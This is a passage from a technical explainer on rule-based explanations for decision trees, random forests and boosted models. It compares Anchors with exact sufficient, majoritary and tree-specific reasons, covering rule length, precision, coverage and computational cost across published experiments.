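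### Anchors with opposite predictions

Two anchors may apply to the same case and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision. Since the model makes only one prediction for each input, any input in the overlap must be an exception to at least one of the anchors. If two anchors each cover 10% of inputs with a precision of at least 0.95, each one's exceptions make up at most 0.5% of all inputs. The overlap can therefore contain at most 1% of inputs, but high precision can't rule it out entirely.

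In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 set-up on three datasets and generated an anchor for every validation record. For every pair of anchors with opposite predictions, they used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy both. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that overlapped.

| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
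|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Even a small percentage can mean many conflicts. For boosted trees on Adult, 565 anchors produced 3,195 overlapping pairs. A pair counts even if no real person falls into the overlap, so these figures don't show how often users would encounter a conflict.

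Siala and colleagues suggest that better models tend to have less overlap, but on the lending data, logistic regression had by far the most overlap despite having the second-highest test accuracy of the four models. When users encounter a conflict, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a warning, further investigation and perhaps a higher precision threshold.

### Checking anchors without sampling

For a single decision tree, a program can calculate a rule's precision exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) did this for anchors on seven datasets, with up to 500 inputs from each. They ran Anchors at its default threshold of 0.95, once with the original training data and once with artificial data in which all combinations of values were equally likely. In both cases, they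 measured precision over equally likely combinations.

| Dataset | Length (training data) | Precision (training data) | Length (uniform data) | Precision (uniform data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.0 | 76.8% | 10.0 | 93.7% |
| Dermatology | 4.8 | 32.9% | 13.1 | 87.2% |
| Chess endgames | 7.9 | 69.4% | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| Letter | 13.2 | 71.3% | 13.7 | 66.3% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 33.6% | 19.2 | 75.0% |
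| Spambase | 6.3 | 63.3% | 28.0 | 65.3% |
| Texture | 16.5 | 32.2% | 17.5 | 31.6% |

The low precision with training data does not by itself break the guarantee, because Anchors certified those rules for one distribution and the count used another. It does show that a rule certified for one distribution can have low precision on another. With uniform data, the two distributions should have matched, yet average precision reached 95% on only one of the seven datasets. One possible reason, which Izza and colleagues point out, is that the Anchors code can generate samples from outside the distribution of the data it receives.

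Many of the extra conditions added little. On the Texture data, anchors averaged more than 16 conditions, but over 80% of the features they used were not on the input's path through the tree. On Adult, an exact method found rules for the same tree averaging 6.3 conditions, with a precision of 98.6%, so a rule didn't need ten conditions to be that precise.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checked anchors more strictly, by looking for even one exception. It translated boosted trees into logical constraints and used a solver to search the whole input space for an input that satisfied an anchor but received a different prediction. The solver found one for more than 99% of anchors on two of the five datasets, and more than 80% on two others. These anchors could still have a precision of 0.95 or higher, since a single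 exception was enough to fail the check.

Some exceptions are ordinary, though. A small boosted model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues needed six conditions to exclude every exception: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

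*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with a precision below 1 is "fully uninformative" about a decision tree if the tree can have any depth. A precision of 0.95, for example, leaves 5% of the rule's region unconstrained, so a deep enough tree can still make any predictions at a given set of points. This is a worst case, and trees trained on real data may behave much more regularly. Limiting the tree's depth makes such anchors informative. An anchor with a precision of 1 is informative at any depth because it fixes the prediction for every input it covers.

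## Boundary cases and boosted trees: when rules become very long

State and colleagues found anchors averaging 2.66 conditions for a boosted model on the Adult data, at a precision threshold of 0.95. On the same dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions, and Takemura and Inoue report an average of 93.60 for a different boosted model.

Rules can become long for two reasons. The input being explained may lie close to the model's decision boundary, where small changes to the input can change the prediction. Or the prediction may depend on so many features that no small set of them determines it, even for an input far from the boundary.

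### Inputs with nothing to spare

The lender's applicant with all four features has 8 points and needs only 5, so the rule {a, b} is enough. An applicant with b, c and d but not a has exactly 5 points. The lender would decline this applicant if any one of those three features were missing, so an exception-free rule needs all three as conditions. Being on the boundary doesn't always lengthen a rule. An applicant with only a and b also has exactly 5 points, and the rule is still {a, b}.

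In Ribeiro and colleagues' example from the Adult data, a model predicts with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. He is a white, married American aged 28 to 37, a husband with a high-school education and a blue-collar job in the private sector. He has no capital gain and a low capital loss, and works at most 40 hours a week. The anchor fixes nine of these twelve features, leaving out only his private-sector employment, capital gain and working hours. Ribeiro and colleagues say that almost any change to his record would change the prediction.

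Part of that length may come from how Anchors generates altered inputs. Among real people, a husband is a married man, so the conditions "husband", "married" and "male" nearly repeat one another. But the altered inputs can include husbands who are female or have never married. The model may treat these impossible people differently, and fixing all three features excludes them. If so, the extra conditions barely reduce coverage among real people.

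A long anchor also doesn't show which features favoured the prediction. One would expect a high-school education and a blue-collar job to make a high salary less likely, but the rule lists both alongside marriage. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this anchor reveals little except that the man is near the boundary. For such cases they suggest LIME, their earlier method, which approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of features. The weights show whether each feature counts for or against the prediction, but people may apply them to inputs where they no longer hold.

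Ribeiro and colleagues expect narrow rules for very rare classes too, and simple arithmetic sets a limit on their coverage. The inputs that satisfy a rule and get its prediction cannot outnumber all the inputs that get that prediction. Therefore

coverage(R) × precision(R) ≤ share of all inputs that get the rule's prediction

If a model predicts some class for 1% of inputs, a rule for that class with a precision of 0.95 can cover at most about 1.05% of inputs. Such rules also tend to be longer than rules for common classes. Suppose each added condition triples the odds of the class among the inputs covered. A precision of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so a rule needs three conditions if the class starts at even odds and seven if it makes up 1% of predictions.

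### Scores made of many small parts

Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, give an example with three boosted trees, which predict the positive class when their outputs add up to more than zero. For the explained input, the trees return 600, 500 and 400, a total of 1,500. Their lowest possible outputs are −500, −400 and −200. A condition on feature x4 raises the second tree's minimum to 300, and one on x5 raises the third tree's to 400. The total is then at least −500 + 300 + 400 = 200, so these two conditions guarantee the prediction without any condition for the first tree, even though it contributed the most.

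With three trees, two conditions can settle the total. With hundreds of small outputs, each condition may make little difference. To see how much this can matter, consider a model with m independent features, each of which adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. The prediction is positive when the total is above zero. The explained input has a plus on every feature, so it is as far from the boundary as any input can be. If a rule fixes k features, the other m − k remain coin tosses, and

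precision = P( sum of m − k random ±1 points > −k )

| Features | Conditions for precision 0.95 | Coverage of that rule | Conditions for no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 5 |
| 25 | 7 | 1 in 128 | 13 |
| 101 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 51 |

Rule length grows roughly with the square root of the number of features for a fixed precision threshold, but in proportion to the number of features if the rule must have no exceptions.

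The figures would be the same for a random forest of 101 trees that each tested a different feature and cast one vote. In practice, each tree in a forest is trained to predict the class by itself, so many trees are likely to rely on the same few strong features. Fixing those features then secures many votes at once. Each boosted tree is instead trained to correct the errors left by earlier ones, which may give weaker features more influence. But a few features can still dominate the total, and then a short rule is enough. We therefore can't determine from the arithmetic whether boosted models need longer rules than forests.

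Boosting can also produce long lists of conditions that involve few features. Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2021) point out in *gbt-HIPS* that the threshold for a numerical feature can shift slightly from one tree to the next, because each round of training reweights the records. Many thresholds may then represent a single boundary, and a rule that listed them all would be long, with mostly redundant conditions.

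### The LightGBM experiment

Takemura and Inoue trained a decision tree, a random forest and a boosted model on each of 14 public datasets, which ranged from 270 heart patients to 299,285 census records. They built the boosted models with the software library LightGBM. They split each dataset into five folds and tested on each fold in turn after training on the other four, tuning the models separately each time. They then drew 100 inputs from each test fold and explained the models' predictions using both Anchors, at a threshold of 0.95, and a method of their own.

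Their method collects the paths the input follows through the trees and replaces the class at the end of each path with the whole model's prediction. A logic solver then selects a path, favouring short ones that had high precision and coverage on the training data. For LightGBM on Adult, one such rule predicts a high income for someone who works more than 30.5 hours a week, is a husband or wife, and has one of seven education levels and one of five occupation types.

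These rules stay short because they cannot have more conditions than the tree has levels. *Knowledge Representation Methods for Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning* (Takemura, 2022) contrasts them with Anchors, which can add as many conditions as its precision guarantee requires. The path rules have no such guarantee, because the other trees can outweigh the one the path came from.

The table shows the average length and coverage of the anchors for six of the datasets.

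| Dataset | Length (forest) | Coverage (forest) | Length (LightGBM) | Coverage (LightGBM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.07 | 0.36 | 93.60 | 0.01 |
| Taiwan credit | 1.57 | 0.61 | 141.96 | 0.01 |
| Cars | 2.23 | 0.21 | 20.46 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 2.89 | 0.14 | 25.54 | 0.03 |
| Voting | 2.23 | 0.42 | 14.78 | 0.05 |
| Autism | 2.45 | 0.08 | 1.55 | 0.11 |

Anchors ran out of memory on the largest dataset. On 12 of the other 13, its rules for LightGBM averaged between 15 and 142 conditions, while its rules for the forest averaged fewer than five on every dataset. The exception was autism, where the LightGBM rules were slightly shorter than the forest rules and covered slightly more instances. An earlier run in Takemura's thesis gave almost the same LightGBM averages on Adult and Taiwan credit (92.88 and 141.25 conditions), so the long rules were not due to chance in sampling.

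### Did the guarantee require such long rules?

Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision guarantee may have forced Anchors to produce more specific rules. Their own rules for the same LightGBM models offer a way to test this.

| Dataset | Length of path rules | Precision of path rules | Coverage of path rules | Precision of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
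| Taiwan credit | 3.99 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Cars | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 2.40 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Voting | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Autism | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

On Adult and cars, the two methods' precision differed so much that their rule lengths are hard to compare. The path rules on Adult were still informative, with an average precision of 0.87. An empty rule would average about 0.68, because LightGBM's published precision and recall imply that it predicted a high income for about a fifth of people.

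On Taiwan credit, heart disease and voting, path rules with two to four conditions had an average precision above 0.95. On voting, they were shorter and more precise than the anchors and had higher coverage. Some individual path rules may have fallen below the threshold, and Anchors certifies precision on altered inputs, where a rule may be less precise than on real records. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain why a path rule needed four conditions and an anchor needed 142.

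On the Taiwan credit data, LightGBM predicted that about 12% of customers would default and the forest about 10%, judging from the models' precision and recall. For the majority predicted not to default, even an empty rule therefore has a precision of about 0.88 for LightGBM and 0.90 for the forest. With such similar starting precision, it is also hard to see why Anchors would need 142 conditions for LightGBM when it needed fewer than two on average for the forest.

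The LightGBM models were also no larger than the forests. On Adult, LightGBM used fewer trees, with an average maximum depth of 5, compared with 9 for the forest. On heart disease, it used about 33 trees and the forest used 288. LightGBM also produced fewer candidate rules than the forest on every dataset. Model size alone therefore does not explain the long rules, though a smaller model can have a more intricate boundary.

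The LightGBM anchors were long even on the cars and voting datasets, which have no numerical features. Where there are numerical features, the ranges that Anchors uses may also not match the cut-offs in the trees, which could force it to add conditions a path rule doesn't need.

### What the long anchors appear to contain

Adult has only 12 features, four numerical and eight categorical. Any conjunction can be written with at most 16 conditions: a lower and an upper limit for each numerical feature, and one set of allowed values for each categorical feature. Rules that average 93.60 conditions must therefore repeat thresholds or use separate conditions for individual values of a feature. Separate conditions would occur if the software turned "occupation" into one yes/no column for sales, another for technical support, and so on.

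The cars results suggest that each feature value was encoded as a separate yes/no column. The six features have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 possible values, which would make 21 columns, and the average rule, with 20.46 conditions, would fix nearly all of them. On ionosphere, a radar dataset with 34 numerical features and no categorical ones, the average was 31.10 conditions. In both cases, Anchors seems to have fixed almost everything about the input, as it does when no shorter rule passes its test.

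The coverage figures support the same conclusion. If coverage was measured on the 100 inputs drawn from each fold, a rule that covered only its own input would score 0.01. No method scored lower on any model or dataset, and the LightGBM anchors averaged 0.01 on six datasets. A precision of 1.00 is then not very informative, because a rule that covers only the explained input cannot have an exception.

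A software mismatch could explain why the Anchors rules fixed so many features. Anchors tests whether f(z) = f(x), which works when the model returns a class. But LightGBM's native interface returns a probability for two-class problems, and some of the settings that Takemura and Inoue list, such as `num_boost_round`, belong to that interface. If they gave Anchors these probabilities without converting them to classes, a change from 0.91 to 0.90 would count as a different prediction. Only a rule that fixed nearly every feature the model used could then pass the test.

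Such a mismatch would not have affected the tree and the forest if they returned classes, as they do by default in scikit-learn, which Takemura and Inoue used for general machine learning. It would also explain why, on the autism data, the anchors for LightGBM had the same average length, precision and coverage as those for the single decision tree. LightGBM produced only two candidate rules there, so its probability could take only two values, and comparing probabilities would give the same answer as comparing classes.

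This explanation is a conjecture. Intricate LightGBM boundaries on the other datasets would also explain the autism result, since a model with a single split has a simple boundary. Takemura and Inoue have published their code, so someone could check what output Anchors received. The earlier run in Takemura's thesis isn't independent evidence, because the thesis links to the same code repository and the run may have had the same problem.

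### Other results for boosted trees

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues measured the coverage of anchors for three types of model. Logistic regression, a linear model, has the simplest boundary of the three.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Recidivism | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Lending | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

Anchors for boosted trees covered about 9% fewer people than anchors for logistic regression on Adult, 29% fewer on recidivism and under 1% fewer on lending. Precision for the two models differed by no more than about one percentage point on each dataset. The neural network had the lowest coverage on all three datasets. A more flexible model may well get narrower rules, but the loss of coverage for boosted trees was modest. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test a random forest or report rule lengths, so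 we can't use their results to compare boosted trees with forests.

State and colleagues' experiment is closer to the LightGBM experiment because it used the same method, dataset and threshold. Its anchors for boosted trees were about one thirty-fifth as long as the LightGBM anchors and had about 17 times the coverage. The models and settings differed, but the result shows that boosted trees on this dataset don't always produce long anchors.

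The conflicts that Siala and colleagues counted provide indirect evidence about rule length. For boosted trees on Adult, each anchor overlapped with an average of about 11 anchors for the opposite prediction. Rules that fixed nearly everything about one person could hardly overlap so often. The rate of overlap was only slightly higher than for the forest.

Hatwell and colleagues explained boosted models on nine datasets, using up to 1,000 inputs from each. They report that average rule lengths for Anchors roughly followed those for their own method, gbt-HIPS, which never produced the longest rules in the comparison. On the Adult dataset, Anchors averaged 0.24 seconds per explanation in their study and 27.92 seconds in the LightGBM experiment. Different computers and settings could explain some of that gap, but a search that adds dozens of conditions would also take much longer.

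gbt-HIPS builds a rule from the tests on the explained input's paths. It uses only the trees whose output has the same sign as the total, and divides each tree's output among the tests on its path according to how much each test changes the mix of classes. It then groups nearby thresholds and adds up the scores of matching tests. Starting from an empty rule, it tries the tests in order of their scores and keeps those that improve a measure similar to precision, which also penalises very narrow rules. Finally, it removes conditions that contribute little.

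Across the nine datasets, gbt-HIPS rules had an average coverage of 0.16 to 0.75 and a precision of 0.85 to 0.98. The method does not guarantee a precision of 0.95, so some of its rules may cover more records because they allow more exceptions. But one rule, for a randomly chosen person in the Adult data, covered 53.8% of the training records with a precision of 98.8%. It predicted an income of at most 50,000 dollars if the logarithm of capital gain was at most 8.67 and the person was not married to a civilian.

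This was a favourable case, because most people in the dataset are in the lower income class. It still shows that a boosted model's prediction can depend mainly on two features. When Hatwell and colleagues reversed the condition on capital gain, precision fell by 85.0 percentage points. Reversing the condition on marital status lowered it by 39.4 points. In the coin-toss model with 101 features, no single condition could change precision this much.

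More recent work does not directly compare rule lengths for forests and boosted trees. Takemura and colleagues limited both kinds of model to 100 trees and tested them on 20 datasets, but they reported rule lengths only for forests. They also excluded Anchors because it has no formal guarantee. Forests can also need very long rules when no exceptions are allowed, so boosting is not necessary for long rules.

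The evidence therefore does not establish that boosting causes very long anchors. The only experiment to find a large difference between boosted trees and forests may have had a software problem, and other studies found anchors for boosted models that were much shorter or had much wider coverage on some of the same data. Boosted trees may still produce somewhat longer rules than forests. A fair test would train both on the same encoded data to similar accuracy, give Anchors each model's predicted class, and compare rules for inputs with similar predicted probabilities. Matching the probabilities would help separate the effect of an intricate boundary from the effect of an input being close to it.

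## Rules with no exceptions and how far they can be shortened

A program can construct a rule with no exceptions for any random forest prediction without searching for one. It follows the input through every tree that votes for the predicted class and collects all the conditions on those paths. Any other input that meets these conditions takes the same paths through those trees, so the same majority votes for the same class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, call this rule the direct reason. For boosted trees, the program has to collect conditions from all the trees, because a tree that counts against the prediction could otherwise count against it more heavily for another input that meets the rule.

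A direct reason is usually much longer than necessary. A program can shorten it to a sufficient reason by removing conditions until removing any other would allow an exception. A prediction can have several sufficient reasons, and the shortest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest conditions.

Audemard and colleagues give an example with three trees that classify orchids as *Cattleya* or not from four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which the plant spreads sideways shoot by shoot. Together, the trees classify a plant as a *Cattleya* if its growth is sympodial and it has either fragrant flowers or both large flowers and one or two leaves. For a plant with all four features, the direct reason contains all four. The two sufficient reasons are "fragrant and sympodial" and the longer "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial".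 No condition can be removed from either.

A path in a single decision tree can also contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree tests feature a first, then tests feature b on both branches, and approves exactly when b is yes. An applicant with both features follows a path with two conditions, but b alone determines the decision. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this kind of redundancy to argue that even decision trees need explaining.

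### Exceptions that almost never occur

Anchors allows some exceptions and checks for them by sampling. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of feature values, including those that will never occur, so it needs enough conditions to exclude every combination that would change the prediction. How many conditions this adds depends on why the exceptions are rare.

Suppose the lender's model also declined anyone with a fraud alert, and that one applicant in 10,000 had one. The rule {a, b} would then have a precision of 0.9999. Adding the condition "no fraud alert" would remove the exceptions and lower coverage only from 0.25 to 0.249975.

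Now suppose the lender instead records ten more coin-toss features, and the model declines applicants with both a and b only if all ten are no. One in 1,024 of the applicants covered by {a, b} is then an exception. To exclude these exceptions, the rule must fix one of the ten features at yes. This lowers coverage from 0.25 to 0.125, so half the applicants the rule covered lose the explanation.

Some exceptions to a rule are impossible inputs, such as the female husbands among the altered inputs that Anchors draws. The rule can still need extra conditions to exclude them, unless the user gives the program facts about marriage as constraints.

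### Merging thresholds

The simplest way to shorten a rule is to keep only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each feature. For example, "above 3, above 5 and at most 9" becomes "above 5 and at most 9". The same inputs satisfy the shortened rule, so its precision and coverage don't change.

Merging can remove most of a rule. PyXAI's *Tree-Specific Explanations*, part of the documentation for a library that explains tree models, has an example with 100 boosted trees trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The trees contain 38 different yes/no conditions, and the rule for one man uses 28 of them. After merging, it has nine:

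- fewer than one prior offence
- a score factor below one
- over 45
- not under 25
- not African American
- not Asian
- not Hispanic
- of another race
- not female

Eight of the nine features are yes/no, so about 20 of the original 28 conditions must have been limits on the number of prior offences. The limit "fewer than one" implies all the others.

A human reader could shorten the rule further. Anyone over 45 is not under 25, so the rule doesn't need both conditions. If each person has only one recorded race, "of another race" also makes the three conditions before it unnecessary. That leaves five conditions, with the same coverage among real people. Merging thresholds misses these redundancies because they connect different features.

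A program that removes conditions must also account for how thresholds are related. Suppose a model approves only when two trees both vote yes, one if x is above 3 and the other if x is above 5. The condition "x above 5" is enough. But if the program treats the two tests as unrelated, it will allow for an impossible input that is above 5 but not above 3, and keep both conditions to exclude it.

### Deleting conditions one at a time

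Unlike merging conditions, deleting them can make a rule cover more inputs. A program starts from a rule with no exceptions and tries to remove each condition in turn. After each removal, a solver looks for an input that satisfies the remaining conditions but gets a different prediction. The program puts the condition back only if the solver finds such an input. One pass is enough, because a condition that was needed in a longer rule is still needed when the rule gets shorter.

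For the lender's applicant with all four features, the result depends on the order:

- Starting with d, the program removes d and then c. It can't remove b, because an applicant with only a and d has 4 points and needs 5. It can't remove a either, so it returns {a, b}.
- Starting with a, the program finds that b, c and d still guarantee 5 points. Removing any of those would allow a total below 5, so it returns {b, c, d}.

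Deletion can therefore end at the longer and narrower of the two sufficient reasons.

For boosted trees, finding a counterexample is the difficult step because the prediction depends on the sum of many outputs. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of compulsory logical constraints while maximising the total weight of the optional constraints it satisfies. The compulsory constraints describe the trees and the rule, including the order of the thresholds on each feature. For each rival class, the solver maximises that class's total minus the predicted class's total. If this maximum is negative for every rival, the rule has no exceptions.

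Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that sorts iris flowers into three species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, "setosa" gets a score of 0.723. With only the petal length fixed, "versicolor" can reach at most 0.641 and "virginica" stays at −0.416, so deletion removes the other three features. The resulting rule requires a petal length of exactly 1.4, so it could still be very narrow unless a further step widens that value into a range.

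The difficulty of each check depends on the model. For a single decision tree, the whole process takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For a forest, Audemard and colleagues proved that even checking one rule is coNP-complete, which means that no fast method works for every forest unless P = NP. Typical forests are much easier to check, and solvers often finish within seconds.

### What deletion recovered

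Takemura and Inoue used PyXAI to compute direct and sufficient reasons for the forests and single trees in their experiment. They turned off PyXAI's simplification of conditions to match their own method, which does not simplify rules. The table gives average lengths and coverage for seven of the forests. The column "most needed after merging" counts two conditions per numerical feature and one per categorical feature, which is enough to express any rule.

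| Dataset | Length (direct) | Length (sufficient) | Most needed after merging | Coverage (direct) | Coverage (sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 107.51 | 18.80 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Taiwan credit | 479.19 | 42.56 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| German credit | 167.86 | 71.99 | 27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ionosphere | 314.19 | 126.37 | 68 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Census | 241.58 | 10.80 | 47 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
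| Cars | 20.95 | 4.85 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Voting | 44.46 | 9.86 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

On Taiwan credit, deletion removed more than 90% of the conditions, but coverage rose only from about one customer in 100 to four in 100. Merging alone would have cut the direct reasons from 479 conditions to at most 36, which is fewer than deletion left, without changing coverage. Much of the fall in length therefore came from removing repetition. Takemura and Inoue suggested only that simplification might help.

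In the ionosphere results, the sufficient reasons averaged 126 conditions, although 68 are enough to express any rule. On average, at least 58 conditions must therefore have been implied by others. PyXAI apparently treated each threshold as a separate yes/no feature, because a solver that took the relationships between thresholds into account would have let the program delete the implied conditions. Using those relationships might have produced wider rules as well as shorter ones.

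Single trees gained far more coverage than forests did, from far fewer deletions. On Adult, the average rule for a single tree shrank from 8.65 conditions to 5.32, and its coverage rose from 0.10 to 0.33. On Taiwan credit, it shrank from 6.67 conditions to 2.91, and coverage rose from 0.15 to 0.61. For the Adult forest, removing about 89 conditions raised coverage only from 0.01 to 0.03. Most conditions in a forest's direct reason exclude almost no one beyond those the remaining conditions already exclude.

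On Adult and Taiwan credit, the anchors for the same forests allowed about one exception in a hundred and had 12 to 15 times the coverage of the sufficient reasons. Part of that gap may come from the deletion order, since another order could have led to a wider rule. On cars, the anchors and sufficient reasons had almost the same coverage.

The sufficient reasons should have had a precision of exactly 1, but their measured average was 0.99 on Adult, cars and heart disease. One possible cause is that PyXAI's guarantee applies to a majority vote of the trees, whereas scikit-learn's forests average the trees' class probabilities, and the two methods can disagree on close cases. Another possible cause is a bug in PyXAI. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) left PyXAI out of their comparison in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* because of "documented implementation defects".

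### Searching for the shortest rule

Deleting conditions in one order doesn't show whether another order would have given a shorter rule. To be certain, a program has to search through possible rules and, for each one, through the inputs that might be exceptions. Audemard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a forest has a sufficient reason with at most k conditions is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class can involve this kind of nested search, and researchers generally believe that the hardest of them are harder than any problem in NP.

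The search was also impractical in their experiments. They trained ten forests on each of 15 datasets and picked 25 inputs for each forest, 3,750 in all. With a limit of 600 seconds per input, they found a shortest sufficient reason for only ten inputs, all from COMPAS.

An approach that needs less computation is to run deletion in several orders and keep the shortest result. The resulting rule has no exceptions, but it is not guaranteed to be the shortest possible. Even the shortest possible rule may not cover the most inputs.

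### Requiring the same majority of trees

Checking a rule for a forest is hard partly because different trees can form the majority for different inputs. A majoritary reason avoids this difficulty by guaranteeing the votes of a fixed majority of the trees, and removing any of its conditions must break that property. A program can check each tree separately, so deleting conditions to shorten a rule needs no solver and runs quickly even on large forests.

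The drawback is that a majoritary reason may include unnecessary conditions. In the orchid example, "fragrant and sympodial" guarantees that at least two of the three trees classify the plant as a *Cattleya*, but not always the same two. A majoritary reason needs a third condition to fix which trees agree, and all three majoritary reasons for that plant have three conditions. Audemard and colleagues proved that for some forests every majoritary reason is longer than any sufficient reason, and that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

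In the experiments, however, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than sufficient reasons. This may be because each majoritary reason was the shortest result from 50 random deletion orders, while only one sufficient reason was computed. Majoritary reasons have no exceptions, so trying to delete more conditions with a solver could only shorten them or leave them the same length.

Finding the shortest majoritary reason is NP-complete, so it is hard, but easier than finding the shortest sufficient reason. The search was feasible for a forest of 25 trees that used 13 features to predict whether students would get jobs. It did not finish within 600 seconds for a forest of 85 trees that used 5,000 features to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s. A solver that returns the best rule found so far gave much shorter rules than the sufficient reasons after ten seconds.

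More recently, Takemura and colleagues counted the majoritary reasons for individual predictions. They used answer set programming, in which a user describes the rules they want as logical constraints and a solver lists the solutions. The trees in their forests had a depth of at most six. The table gives averages for predictions where the solver listed every majoritary reason within 100 seconds.

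| Dataset | Majoritary reasons per prediction | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 22,086 | 13.9 |
| Breast cancer | 48,203 | 30.6 |
| Adult | 72,112 | 77.3 |
| Titanic | 127,778 | 212.9 |

The solver completed the list for only 6.4% of inputs across 20 datasets, and PyXAI for 0.4%, so these predictions may not be typical. The lengths are averages over all the majoritary reasons, not just the shortest, and they count threshold conditions separately. Still, a user who receives one rule for a prediction on the Adult dataset may be seeing one of tens of thousands. Listing them would let the user choose one they prefer, such as a rule that avoids features that are hard to check.

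When only one reason was needed, answer set programming found a majoritary reason for 98.7% of inputs and a sufficient reason for 57.7%, while PyXAI succeeded for every input in both cases. Takemura and colleagues attribute the difficulties partly to memory use, which can grow exponentially as the solver writes out the possible combinations.

### Adding up each tree's worst case

Boosted trees add up their outputs instead of voting, but a similar shortcut works for them. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023) introduced tree-specific explanations in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*. A rule passes their test if the worst outputs it allows from each tree still add up to the same prediction, as in the earlier example, where the minimum total was 200. A program deletes conditions as long as the rule still passes. The test treats each tree separately because finding the worst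 case is easy for one tree but hard for the whole sum.

The test can be too cautious, because the trees' worst cases may never occur together. Suppose two trees split on the same yes/no feature. The first returns +2 for yes and −1 for no, and the second returns −1 for yes and +2 for no. Their sum is always +1, so the prediction is always positive and the empty rule has no exceptions. But each tree's worst case is −1, which gives a sum of −2, so the empty rule fails the test. For an input where the feature is yes, the explanation has to include that value, which fixes the outputs at +2 and −1. If the feature is yes for half of all inputs, this needless condition halves the coverage.

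In a three-tree example from PyXAI's documentation, a rule that fixes the first and fourth features is a sufficient reason, and the lowest total it allows is 0.3. The rule still fails the cautious test, which adds the trees' separate worst cases of −0.3, 0.3 and −0.4 to get −0.4. These worst cases cannot all occur together, because the first tree's requires the second feature to be above 1 and the third tree's requires it not to be. A different two-condition rule, which requires the second feature to be above 1 and fixes the fourth, passes the test. In this case, the cautious test changes which rule the user gets but not its length.

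The COMPAS rule with 28 conditions is also a tree-specific explanation. When PyXAI searched for the shortest such explanation, with a limit of five seconds, it found rules with 27 conditions. Merging thresholds shortened the rule much more, from 28 conditions to nine.

Deletion with a solver can also start from a tree-specific explanation. For the COMPAS defendant, the solver would then have to check 28 conditions instead of 38. Audemard and colleagues found that this saved computation on various datasets. In the tests by Takemura and colleagues, PyXAI found a tree-specific explanation for every input within 100 seconds, while answer set programming did so for only 20.8%.

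### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

A rule with no exceptions can still cover inputs about which the model is nearly undecided. For boosted trees with two classes, the total score S is often converted into a probability for the positive class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Suppose the lender does this, with S equal to the applicant's points minus 4.5. An applicant with all four features has a score of 3.5 and an approval probability of 0.97. The rule {a, b} guarantees only 5 points, which gives a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. Someone who read the rule as explaining a confident approval would overestimate the model's confidence for some other applicants the rule covers.

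*Beyond Explaining Predictions* proposes rules that guarantee a minimum confidence chosen by the user. The method again deletes conditions, but the solver now looks for any covered input whose confidence falls below that minimum. To guarantee a probability of 0.9, the lender's rule must ensure at least 7 points. The only three-condition rule that does so is {a, b, c}, which guarantees a probability of 0.92. It is one condition longer than {a, b} and covers half as many applicants.

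In experiments with boosted trees, ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in its prediction for the explained input. The new rules raised the guaranteed confidence with only a "modest increase" in length. *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar guarantee for models that predict a number, such as a price. The output must stay within a chosen interval for every input the rule covers.

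### Changing the model to explain it faster

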